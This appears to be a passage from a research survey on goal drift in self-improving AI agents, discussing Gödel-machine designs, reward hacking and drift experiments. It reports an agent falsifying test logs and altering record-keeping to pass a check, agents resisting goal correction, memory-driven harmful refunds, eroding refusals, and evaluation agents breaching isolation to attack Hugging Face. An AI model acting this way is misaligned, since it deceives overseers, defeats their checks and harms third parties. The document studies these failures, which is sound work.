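Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches and says that the problem isn't fully solvable "in any general and realistic way". He hopes for a strong bias towards the creators' guidelines, without absolute guarantees. His suggestion to try metagoals in present-day systems seems sensible, because the theorem can't show whether a real system's rewrites bring its goals closer together.

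### Correcting a goal that the system protects

Suppose the mathematician realises that she left a condition out of her theorem and tries to add it. If the prover is a realistic agent whose utility function rewards a proof of the formula she typed, it will predict that her correction makes such a proof less likely, so by its own standard it should resist. A Gödel machine would make the correction itself only if it could prove that doing so served its original goal. Both systems would preserve their goal as their designers intended, even though that goal omits a condition the mathematician wanted.

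Everitt and colleagues list this among the problems with realistic agents. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains why greater intelligence wouldn't help. An AI has reason to correct faulty predictions because accurate ones help it pursue any goal. But when it examines a goal that people find strange, it correctly concludes that pursuing the goal is a good way to achieve it.

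Letting a system learn its goal from people does not avoid the problem if learning replaces the utility function, because a realistic agent then has an incentive to stop learning. An assistant that now values serving tea would expect to serve less of it after learning that its owner prefers coffee, so it has a reason to avoid learning this. That incentive disappears if the utility function rewards serving whatever the owner prefers, since learning the preference then helps the assistant achieve its goal. The designers still have to define "prefers" correctly, and a realistic agent will protect whatever definition they write.

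The success-story algorithm keeps or undoes changes to its code according to the reward that follows them, not a written formula. If the mathematician stops rewarding proofs of the old theorem and starts rewarding proofs of the corrected one, code that suits only the old theorem stops earning reward, and the algorithm will tend to undo it. This makes the program easier to correct than a Gödel machine, but also easier to corrupt, because anyone who gains control of the reward can change what the program pursues. The program itself could gain that control.

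## Do current self-improving AI systems keep to their stated goals?

Like the success-story algorithm, most self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 try changes and keep those that seem to help. They score each change on a *benchmark*, a set of automatically scored tasks, so they can compare the old and new versions on the same tasks. The score is a proxy for the stated goal, which is usually broader than the benchmark, such as building a better programmer.

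A language model writes the changes, but in the usual design the model stays the same. The system rewrites the program around it, which engineers often call the *harness*. The harness contains the model's instructions, tools and memory, and sets the order in which the model does things. In a typical round, the system changes an existing version of the agent, scores the result, and decides whether to store it in an *archive*. Later rounds start from versions in the archive.

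### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started their system with a coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analysed the logs of its test runs, proposed a new feature, and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

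The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. Agents learned to replace a passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, to make several attempts and pick the best, and to take earlier attempts into account.

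The system could not change the language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. That version's scores improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, so letting better agents write the changes helped.

The researchers also checked whether the agents had merely adapted to one benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, achieving almost 90% of the gain from a search on Polyglot itself. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent, while the search on SWE-bench gained 30 points. Some of what the system learned was therefore general, but much of the SWE-bench gain seems to depend on practice with that kind of task.

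Other systems can change different parts of themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while working on a problem. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. When an agent's task is coding, practice at the task is also practice at rewriting itself, but an agent that gets better at writing essays doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. A hyperagent can therefore edit the procedure that generates its improvements as well as the part that does the task.

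### A perfect score without the intended fix

The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote a fake log of results from a software test it had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports that the agent then read the log and concluded that its code had passed.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system again, this time scoring agents on how well they avoided such inventions. An automatic check searched each agent's logs for signs of them. One agent partly fixed the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had disobeyed an explicit instruction by altering the record-keeping that the check relied on, so the check no longer found anything wrong.

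Hiding the checking code from the agents while they modified themselves made gaming less frequent. But the check still depended on logs that the agents' own code produced, much as Eurisko's credit system depended on records that H59 could edit.

The run used only three test tasks, but more would not have helped, because the altered record-keeping would have defeated the check on 300 as well. A review of the code changes exposed the false success. The archive makes such a review possible because it stores every agent's ancestry, and Sakana AI says this let the developers catch the problem quickly. Reviews get harder as the changes become more numerous and complicated.

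The system's selection rule had favoured a high score from the start, so the episode isn't evidence that its goal changed during the run. The altered logs revealed an existing difference between scoring well and using tools honestly.

### Errors in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified also had a gap between its stated goal and its effective one. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had screened its tasks to make sure they were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

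When a test is wrong, a search gives no credit for a correct repair and full credit for anything that passes. An agent that learns to guess what the tests will accept can therefore outscore a better programmer. These flaws make the score a less reliable guide to programming ability, particularly near the top, where the remaining failures are more likely to be caused by errors in the benchmark. They don't show that the rise from 20% to 50% was spurious, because the starting agent used the same model and faced the same tests.

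### Which agents make good parents?

A self-improving system also uses scores to decide which agents to modify next. In their work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wang and colleagues measured how well these scores predict how an agent's descendants will perform. For each agent in a finished search, they compared the best score among its descendants with the figure that had guided the search.

A correlation of 1 means that the two figures rise together in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot. For an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the correlations were 0.444 and 0.274 respectively. An agent's own score was therefore only a weak guide to its promise as a parent.

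Their alternative is *clade metaproductivity*, the score that the best agent in a clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search. Nobody knows this in advance, so the system estimates it from results so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{S}{S+F}$$

Here $S$ and $F$ are the numbers of tests that agent $a$ and all its descendants have passed and failed. Suppose two agents have two children each:

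| | Agent's own tests | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 27 of 60, or 45% |
| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 26 of 40 | 45 of 80, or 56% |

A search that ranked agents only by their own scores would choose A, at 60%, over B, at 40%, although A's children are worse than A and B's are better than B. The clade measure ranks B higher. B's second child has been tested more because the system runs more tests on agents that do well, which pulls the estimate towards the best members of the clade, as intended.

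To choose which agent to modify, the system draws a random number for each one and picks the agent with the highest. Each number comes from a distribution that centres near the success rate of the agent's clade and is wider when there have been few tests. The system therefore doesn't always expand the top clade, and an agent with little evidence against it can still be chosen.

Wang and colleagues removed the results most directly tied to the answer and weighted each estimate by the number of tests behind it. The new measure's correlations were then 0.778 and 0.626. The resulting agents were only slightly better: starting from 40% on the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, though the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time.

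A longer run raised an agent's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent's score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on problems from a related benchmark that the search had never used, so overfitting can't account for the whole gain.

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of clade metaproductivity would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, provided that proofs use no resources and only the final agent's score matters. Clade metaproductivity addresses the mismatch between an agent's present score and its descendants' future scores, but it doesn't correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. An agent that found a way to game the tests might pass the trick on to its descendants, whose higher scores would raise the agent's clade metaproductivity and lead the search to produce more of them.

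### Hidden scores

One way to discourage such tricks is to select agents by a score they never see. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that does this. An agent works on a task guided by a public score and submits one solution, which the system then grades on private data.

If one agent submits a solution with a public score of 90 and a private score of 60, and another submits one with scores of 80 and 75, the second agent wins, even though the first did better on the score the agents can see. Over many rounds, this rewards agents that don't rely too heavily on the public score.

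In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the selection tasks did not cover.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its score without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure, on a family of programming tasks not used in the selection. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the production agent. They point out that nothing in the procedure explicitly optimised for this, though the fall is less surprising given that private grading penalises any trick that works only on the public score. The result is still good evidence that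 repeated rewriting doesn't have to move an agent further from its stated goal.

This result has two limitations. The figures come from one run, though two more runs also found improvements. The production agent also wrote all the changes in that run, so the agent being revised never controlled its own next revision. When one of the new agents wrote the changes instead, it continued to find improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did better than the production agent.

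### Evaluators that change

Some goals, such as writing a good scientific paper, have no automatic test. A system that writes papers therefore needs a reviewer, and a fixed AI reviewer has weaknesses that the system can keep exploiting. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the reviewers evolve along with the writers.

The system divides the search into periods. Within each period, the same reviewer judges every writer, while challengers compete to replace it by predicting a fixed set of real decisions to accept or reject papers. At the end of the period, the best predictor takes over, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer because they are no longer comparable. The code that does the scoring and runs the search is off limits to the agents.

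Let $Q$ be a reviewer's true accuracy on the fixed decisions. If the system's estimates of $Q$ are never wrong by more than $\eta$, then

$$Q_{\text{new}}\geq Q_{\text{old}}-2\eta.$$

The factor of two covers the case where the system underrates the old reviewer and overrates the new one. If estimates are accurate to within 0.02, a replacement can lower accuracy by at most 0.04. Ten replacements could lower it by as much as 0.4 if the system made fresh estimates each time and the errors always favoured the new reviewer. If the system instead compares all the reviewers exactly on the whole set, every replacement improves accuracy on that set.

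The fixed decisions constrain the reviewers, but the writers need only satisfy the current reviewer. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the evolved writers' papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. The papers may be better, or they may contain more of what AI judges like. Iacob and colleagues did address one such bias, leniency towards AI-written papers. They had new reviewers practise on AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, rewarding them for rejections, and got a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI work.

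A changing evaluator can also help where ordinary tests exist. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the solve rate on tasks not used in the search from 75.0% to 82.1%. The ordinary tests still determined whether a solution was correct.

The systems differ in how much they can change, but all of them keep some standard out of the agents' reach:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
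|---|---|---|
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | the coding agent's program | language model, benchmark, search procedure |
| Hyperagents | the agent and the procedure that improves it | outside benchmark |
| AIDE² | the research agent's program | language models, private grades, the agent that writes the changes in the main run |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | agents and their reviewers | known correct judgements, scoring code |

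*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that the limits on proving changes safe also apply to testing them if the system that proposes the changes can adapt to the evaluator. Its argument covers today's test suites and AI reviewers, and uses the same family of results as the Löbian obstacle. Such arguments concern what an evaluator can guarantee, not how often a particular evaluator will fail. AIDE²'s results suggest that a well-hidden evaluator can be useful without any guarantee.

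### Side effects on safety

A fixed benchmark can keep a self-improving agent working at its task while the agent gets worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in agents that improve by changing their model, memory, tools or workflow. They use the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads an agent astray in unintended ways.

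Some systems retrain the language model, such as Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested such models on harmful requests before and after training, and all of them had become less safe. When they repeated the training and tested every ten steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the coding training.

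Memory had a larger effect. The coding agent SE-Agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved notes on strategies that seemed to help. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the notes' advice and how much from filling the model's input with coding material. Comparing these notes with unrelated coding notes of the same length would help separate the two effects.

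In another memory experiment, a subgoal came closer to replacing the goal. A customer-service agent stored its actions and the ratings it received over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and that it then associated refunds with good ratings. High ratings had been a sign of good service, but the agent was now getting them by granting refunds at its employer's expense.

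This was a small test, with ten questions every ten rounds. Shao and colleagues got similar results in 40 cases where they wrote the memories themselves. Several leading models chose the historically successful but harmful action in over 60% of cases, and none did so without the memories. These cases show that misleading memories can steer a model, but not how often an agent would form such memories by itself.

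The evidence on tools is less informative about drift. Agents made a tool for a harmless task and then had a chance to use it where security mattered. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, because the tool was insecure or they used it carelessly. They were also bad at spotting malicious code in software from the internet. The best model refused only 7.28% of the infected projects, though that rose to 69.0% when it was instructed to assess safety. These are serious weaknesses, but an agent that has never modified itself could have them too.

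To study workflows, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which searches for a better sequence of steps. After 20 rounds of optimisation on coding tasks, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow seemed harmless. It asked the model for three separate solutions and then combined them into one answer, but the combining step tended to favour the more detailed solution.

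Some arithmetic suggests how little may have changed. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always chose a real solution over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

$$0.363^3\approx 0.048.$$

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Real refusals are not independent, since some requests are more obviously harmful than others, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that a system can become much less safe without its model becoming more willing to do harm. Trying three times and keeping the fullest answer is generally useful, but here it also removed a safeguard that the score did not include.

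### SAHOO's safeguards

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *SAHOO*. Their framework measures drift during self-improvement and stops the process when drift exceeds a threshold. They gave a small language model 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 rounds of revision for each. Average quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average drift index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36, below the threshold of 0.44. There were no rule violations in coding or mathematics, but there were 170 in the truthfulness tasks, over half of them fabrications.

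This is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the experiment without the safeguards for comparison, and say only that such a run would probably have drifted more. The "improved model" in each round is the same model with a new prompt that includes feedback on its last answer, so it's doubtful whether the experiment tests self-modification at all.

The index also measures how far an answer differs from the first one in meaning, vocabulary, layout and distribution. Replacing a wrong proof with a correct one would therefore raise it, while a model that was dishonest throughout would score close to zero. The paper also gives conflicting convergence rates, 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another, with the same count of 173 out of 189 both times. The experiment does show that repeated feedback can improve a small model's answers, and that truthfulness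 improved least.

### Drift or overfitting?

A search can fit its score too closely without modifying itself. *SpecBench* (2026) includes results from an earlier version of the work, in which agents repeatedly optimised programs using public tests. The public score improved without a gain on the real tasks in 73.8% of optimisations of code for graphics processors and 46.8% of those on a benchmark of algorithms. The agents were rewriting other programs and did not change their own goals or methods.

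Luck alone can produce a similar gap between test scores and actual ability, as in the regressional case of Goodhart's law. Suppose a system makes 80 agents that each have a 40% chance of solving any task, and tests each on 50 tasks. If the results are independent, the best agent will score about 57% on average, but it will still average 40% on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing their most promising SWE-bench agents on up to 200 tasks.

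For self-modification to cause drift, the changed agent would also have to make later changes differently, in a way that widened the gap between public and private scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run, in which the original agent wrote every change, is the right design for testing this. One could score the agents from both kinds of run on private tasks and see which kind has the larger gap. The agents compared should have equal public scores, since a better search will probably fit any score more closely.

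By this standard, there is little direct evidence of such drift in current systems. The agent that altered its logs did so after two modifications, but an unmodified agent could have proposed the same change. AIDE² kept the agent that wrote the changes fixed. Absolute-Zero is the strongest candidate, because each version of the model produces the problems and solutions that train the next, and the model's safety declined step by step. But ordinary training on harmless coding data might have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by training a copy of the original model on problems from a fixed source and comparing it with the Absolute-Zero model.

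The leading laboratories have reason to care about this question because their systems now do part of the research that produces the next ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Claude was not fully autonomous on any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figure depends on the judgement of the systems it describes.

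## How can drift be measured, and what do tests of language-model agents show?

The studies of self-improving agents mostly measured test scores, refusals or cheating. Measuring drift itself requires identifying the goal a system is pursuing, and behaviour alone is not enough to identify it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any system that may make mistakes.

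One approach treats behaviour as the product of a goal and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including any biases and errors. Suppose a chess player loses every game. She may be trying to win but playing badly, trying to lose and succeeding, or moving by habit with no preference about the result. Each explanation fits every move she makes. In general, for any behaviour and any goal, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that goal.

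Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal together. By this measure, the explanation from habit is very simple, because it contains little more than the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce. Reversing both the goal and the planner means adding only two minus signs, so an explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify many biases.

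If an agent always made the best choice for its goal, watching it in enough different environments would reveal the goal. But if the agent may be irrational, an odd way of planning can explain its behavior as well as an odd goal can. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring the goal requires some assumptions about goals or planning that observation cannot supply.

Testers can infer a lot about an AI system's goals from fairly modest assumptions, because they can start the same program many times and change only its stated goal or its situation. Suppose a trading program normally buys low-emission shares but stops after reading complaints from investors. It probably hasn't lost the ability to recognise those shares, so the complaints probably affected what it was trying to do. A sceptic could argue instead that the program becomes incompetent at planning whenever investors complain.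 More tests would make that explanation look contrived but couldn't refute it.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this kind of reasoning into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse sees some cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and then moves left or right. For a single choice among $n$ actions, the score is

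$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual behaviour, $S$ is the position of the cheese, $D$ is the move, and $U$ is the utility function the mouse supposedly pursues. The prediction $\pi_\beta$ describes an agent that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. When $\beta$ is zero, this agent moves at random, and when $\beta$ is very large, it makes the best move every time.

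If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50. Guessing one half every time gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A score of 0.19 could mean that the mouse has little interest in cheese or a poor sense of direction. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the scores of systems that do worse than chance could be given a minus sign. This would add the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for, in this case that a system with a goal usually brings it closer.

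One could look for drift by tracking the scores for the stated goal and a suspected subgoal over time. But a high score for the subgoal is not by itself a sign of drift. Suppose a program can influence whether a theorem gets proved only through the library of lemmas it gives to a separate prover. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the program must look at least as goal-directed towards the library as towards the proof. The two goals can be told apart only if the situation changes, for instance if the prover stops using the library.

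An agent can also seem to have a narrower goal than the one it was given, even when it does exactly what its designers rewarded. In a small grid world with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the best behaviour each time. As the target grew, the score for the true goal fell, because doing well by accident became easier. When they searched over many possible goals instead, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal covering only those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did.

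The calculation needs access to the environment to try out other behaviours, and may take too much computation for large problems. The result also depends on which outcomes the tester thinks to measure. Any program that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

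### Indices that compare texts

Text is nevertheless the easiest thing to measure. The drift index that Sahoo and colleagues used weights its four comparisons with the model's first answer as follows:

$$\text{index}=0.38\,\text{meaning}+0.29\,\text{distribution}+0.21\,\text{layout}+0.12\,\text{vocabulary}.$$

For the meaning component, a program converts each answer into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the vectors' directions. Two unrelated texts typically score about 0.5, which adds 0.19 to the index. The layout component covers features such as length and number of lines. If every feature doubles, it reaches its maximum of 1 and adds 0.21, nearly half of the 0.44 at which the system stops. Across these two components, a longer answer to the same question can therefore raise the index more than an answer on a different subject, though a change of subject would also raise the distribution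 component.

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to match people's judgements of which answers had drifted, so the index may be useful for picking out answers to review. But it can't show whether a changed answer serves a different aim. A model that switches from honest advice to promoting a product might keep its layout and most of its vocabulary.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a broader index for groups of cooperating agents, with 12 components that include answer length, tool choice and agreement between agents. The paper reports that drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and appeared after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. Some comparisons are also partly circular. Rath finds that systems with a low index need more human intervention, but the index itself falls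 when people have to correct the agents more often.

### A temporary goal in a trading simulation

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested actions instead of wording. They put agents in charge of a portfolio at a fictional fund and gave each one a goal in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any messages. Each agent had either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock suited either profits or low emissions, so every purchase favoured one goal over the other.

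They kept separate scores for doing the wrong thing and for failing to do the right one:

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e),\qquad GD_{\text{inaction}}=\max(0,\ \psi_e-\psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its stated goal, and $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio still in other stocks. The letter $e$ marks the test run, and $b$ marks a baseline run without pressure or a change of goal. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2 for actions. If it ends the baseline with 5% of its portfolio in other stocks and the test with 30%, it scores 0.25 for inaction.

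Both scores ignore movement towards the stated goal. Arike and colleagues calculated them for each of 20 pairs of runs and then averaged the results, so chance alone can produce a small positive average. If an agent's share were equally likely to be 0.1 above or 0.1 below its baseline, the average score would be 0.05 even without drift.

In one set of runs, the agents received emails from dissatisfied investors and news about more successful competitors. These messages put pressure on the agents to pursue the other goal but contained no order to do so. Agents told simply to maximise profits ended with action scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore reflect a defensible reading of a loose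 instruction, since a human manager might also change course if the fund's investors complained.

Another set of runs tested more directly whether a subgoal can replace the goal it serves. The system prompt gave the agent the goal of cutting emissions, but told it to make profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund was large enough and switch to buying low-emission stocks and selling the others. Longer periods of profit-seeking led to more drift afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64. In 240 runs, some of them with added pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero.

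The separate scores help to interpret these failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost none of the wrong stocks after the switch, but it increasingly failed to sell the ones it already had. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal should have kept buying for profit, so this looks more like a failure to finish the task than a replaced goal. GPT-4o mini is a more likely case of a replaced goal. Arike and colleagues combined the temporary goal with pressure towards profit and asked the agents at the end what their goal was. In a large majority of runs, GPT-4o mini gave an answer close to the profit goal. However, the pressure alone could have caused this.

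Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes of drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with a single meaningless message of the same length, drift was much lower in most cases, so a long gap since the instructions doesn't explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't buy anything, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any other goal.

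### Histories from a weaker model

These models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer ones. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its profit goal and had other models continue it for ten more steps. The system prompt still gave the original goal, but the history contained many decisions that went against it.

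Several models that had resisted the pressure now continued the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal after taking over. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

To measure this, Menon and colleagues used the composition of the portfolio at each step:

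$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{\text{invested for the stated goal}-\text{invested against it}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

A portfolio with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Unlike a running total, this score returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio. But it doesn't distinguish buying the wrong stocks from failing to sell them, and an agent that invests nothing scores 0.5, the same as one that divides its money equally between right and wrong stocks.

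The distinction mattered when the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a temporary goal. In the longer version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the stocks left over from the old one. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered the whole portfolio. But failing to sell those stocks is weak evidence that the old goal had replaced the new one, for the same reason as with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The wording of the instructions can matter too. After taking over a drifting run, GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal only if the prompt explicitly said that the budget included stocks it already held.

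Menon and colleagues also ran what amounts to a swap test. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 steps, they edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, but left the agent's own history in place. In another test, they put one goal in the system prompt and the other in the user's first message.

| Model | Continues a drifting history | Goal swapped in the system prompt | User contradicts the system prompt |
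|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | returns to the goal | switches | always follows the system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | returns only partly | mostly switches | follows it more often than the standard version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | adopts some drift | keeps the old goal | mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | returns only partly | switches | mostly follows the user |
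| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | adopts the drift | switches | mostly follows the user |
| Qwen3-235B | adopts the drift | keeps the old goal | second only to the GPT models |

The models that kept the old goal continued the behavior in their history. The unannounced edit may not have registered, in which case the swap didn't fully take effect. Qwen3-235B shows that obeying the system prompt in a direct conflict doesn't guarantee obeying it against a long history. The Gemini models did nearly the opposite, siding with the user in a direct conflict but reliably switching goals when the system prompt changed.

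In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while under pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that drifted would therefore have been doing what most people think a hospital should do. Menon and colleagues scored the queue by the share of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one pair in the wrong order gives a score of 0.25. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The task was simpler than trading, which may explain the better results.

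### Coding agents and conflicting values

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with the agent's own values. Each agent was given 12 programming requests in a small software project, under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to write passwords directly into the code for convenience in testing, and the opposite rule forbade it. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule.

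The agents broke rules that went against security or privacy much more readily than rules that protected them. GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check to make the program faster. It broke this rule more often as it saw more comments favouring security, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. It showed no such trend when given the opposite rule. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because comments about useful data led it to stop anonymising personal records.

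Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the code for particular patterns, such as a setting that turns anonymity on or off. They also used a second language model to look for violations that the agent had openly planned. Without any pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the rule about writing passwords into the code, but the second model didn't classify these violations as intentional, so they may have been failures to follow the rule rather than signs of a preference for security. For GPT-5 mini and the security check, both methods agreed.

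A swap test would show that GPT-5 mini's choices depended less and less on the instruction, which fits the definition of goal drift. But the new goal was a value the model had probably acquired in training, not a subgoal of the old one, and the comments gave it reasons to act on that value. Some of the comments supposedly came from a colleague's security review or outside auditors, and a careful human programmer might have stopped to ask before following the original rule. The same tendency could let an attacker steer an agent by inventing a security problem.

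*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this drift is hard to catch as it happens because it builds up from steps that each look plausible. Checking the finished work may reveal the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of effort. The paper therefore proposes training a second agent to watch the first and correct any drift it detects.

### The July 2026 incident

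In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a brief investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

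Learning how a scorer works is an obvious subgoal for an agent pursuing a high score. On this reading, the score was the effective goal from the start, as it was for the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that altered its own logs, and no subgoal replaced it. This would be subgoal replacement only if the agents had kept studying the scorer when doing so could no longer improve their results.

The agent didn't concentrate on stealing the answers, which could suggest subgoal replacement. Stealing them seems a shorter route to a high score, so an agent that cared only about the score might have focused on it. But such an agent could also have reason to study the scorer, because that knowledge can help with many tasks and a stolen answer helps with only one. An agent may also look for what counts as success in order to do the task properly. METR's finding therefore fits pursuit of the score better than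 subgoal replacement, though a single episode with no comparison group can't settle the question.

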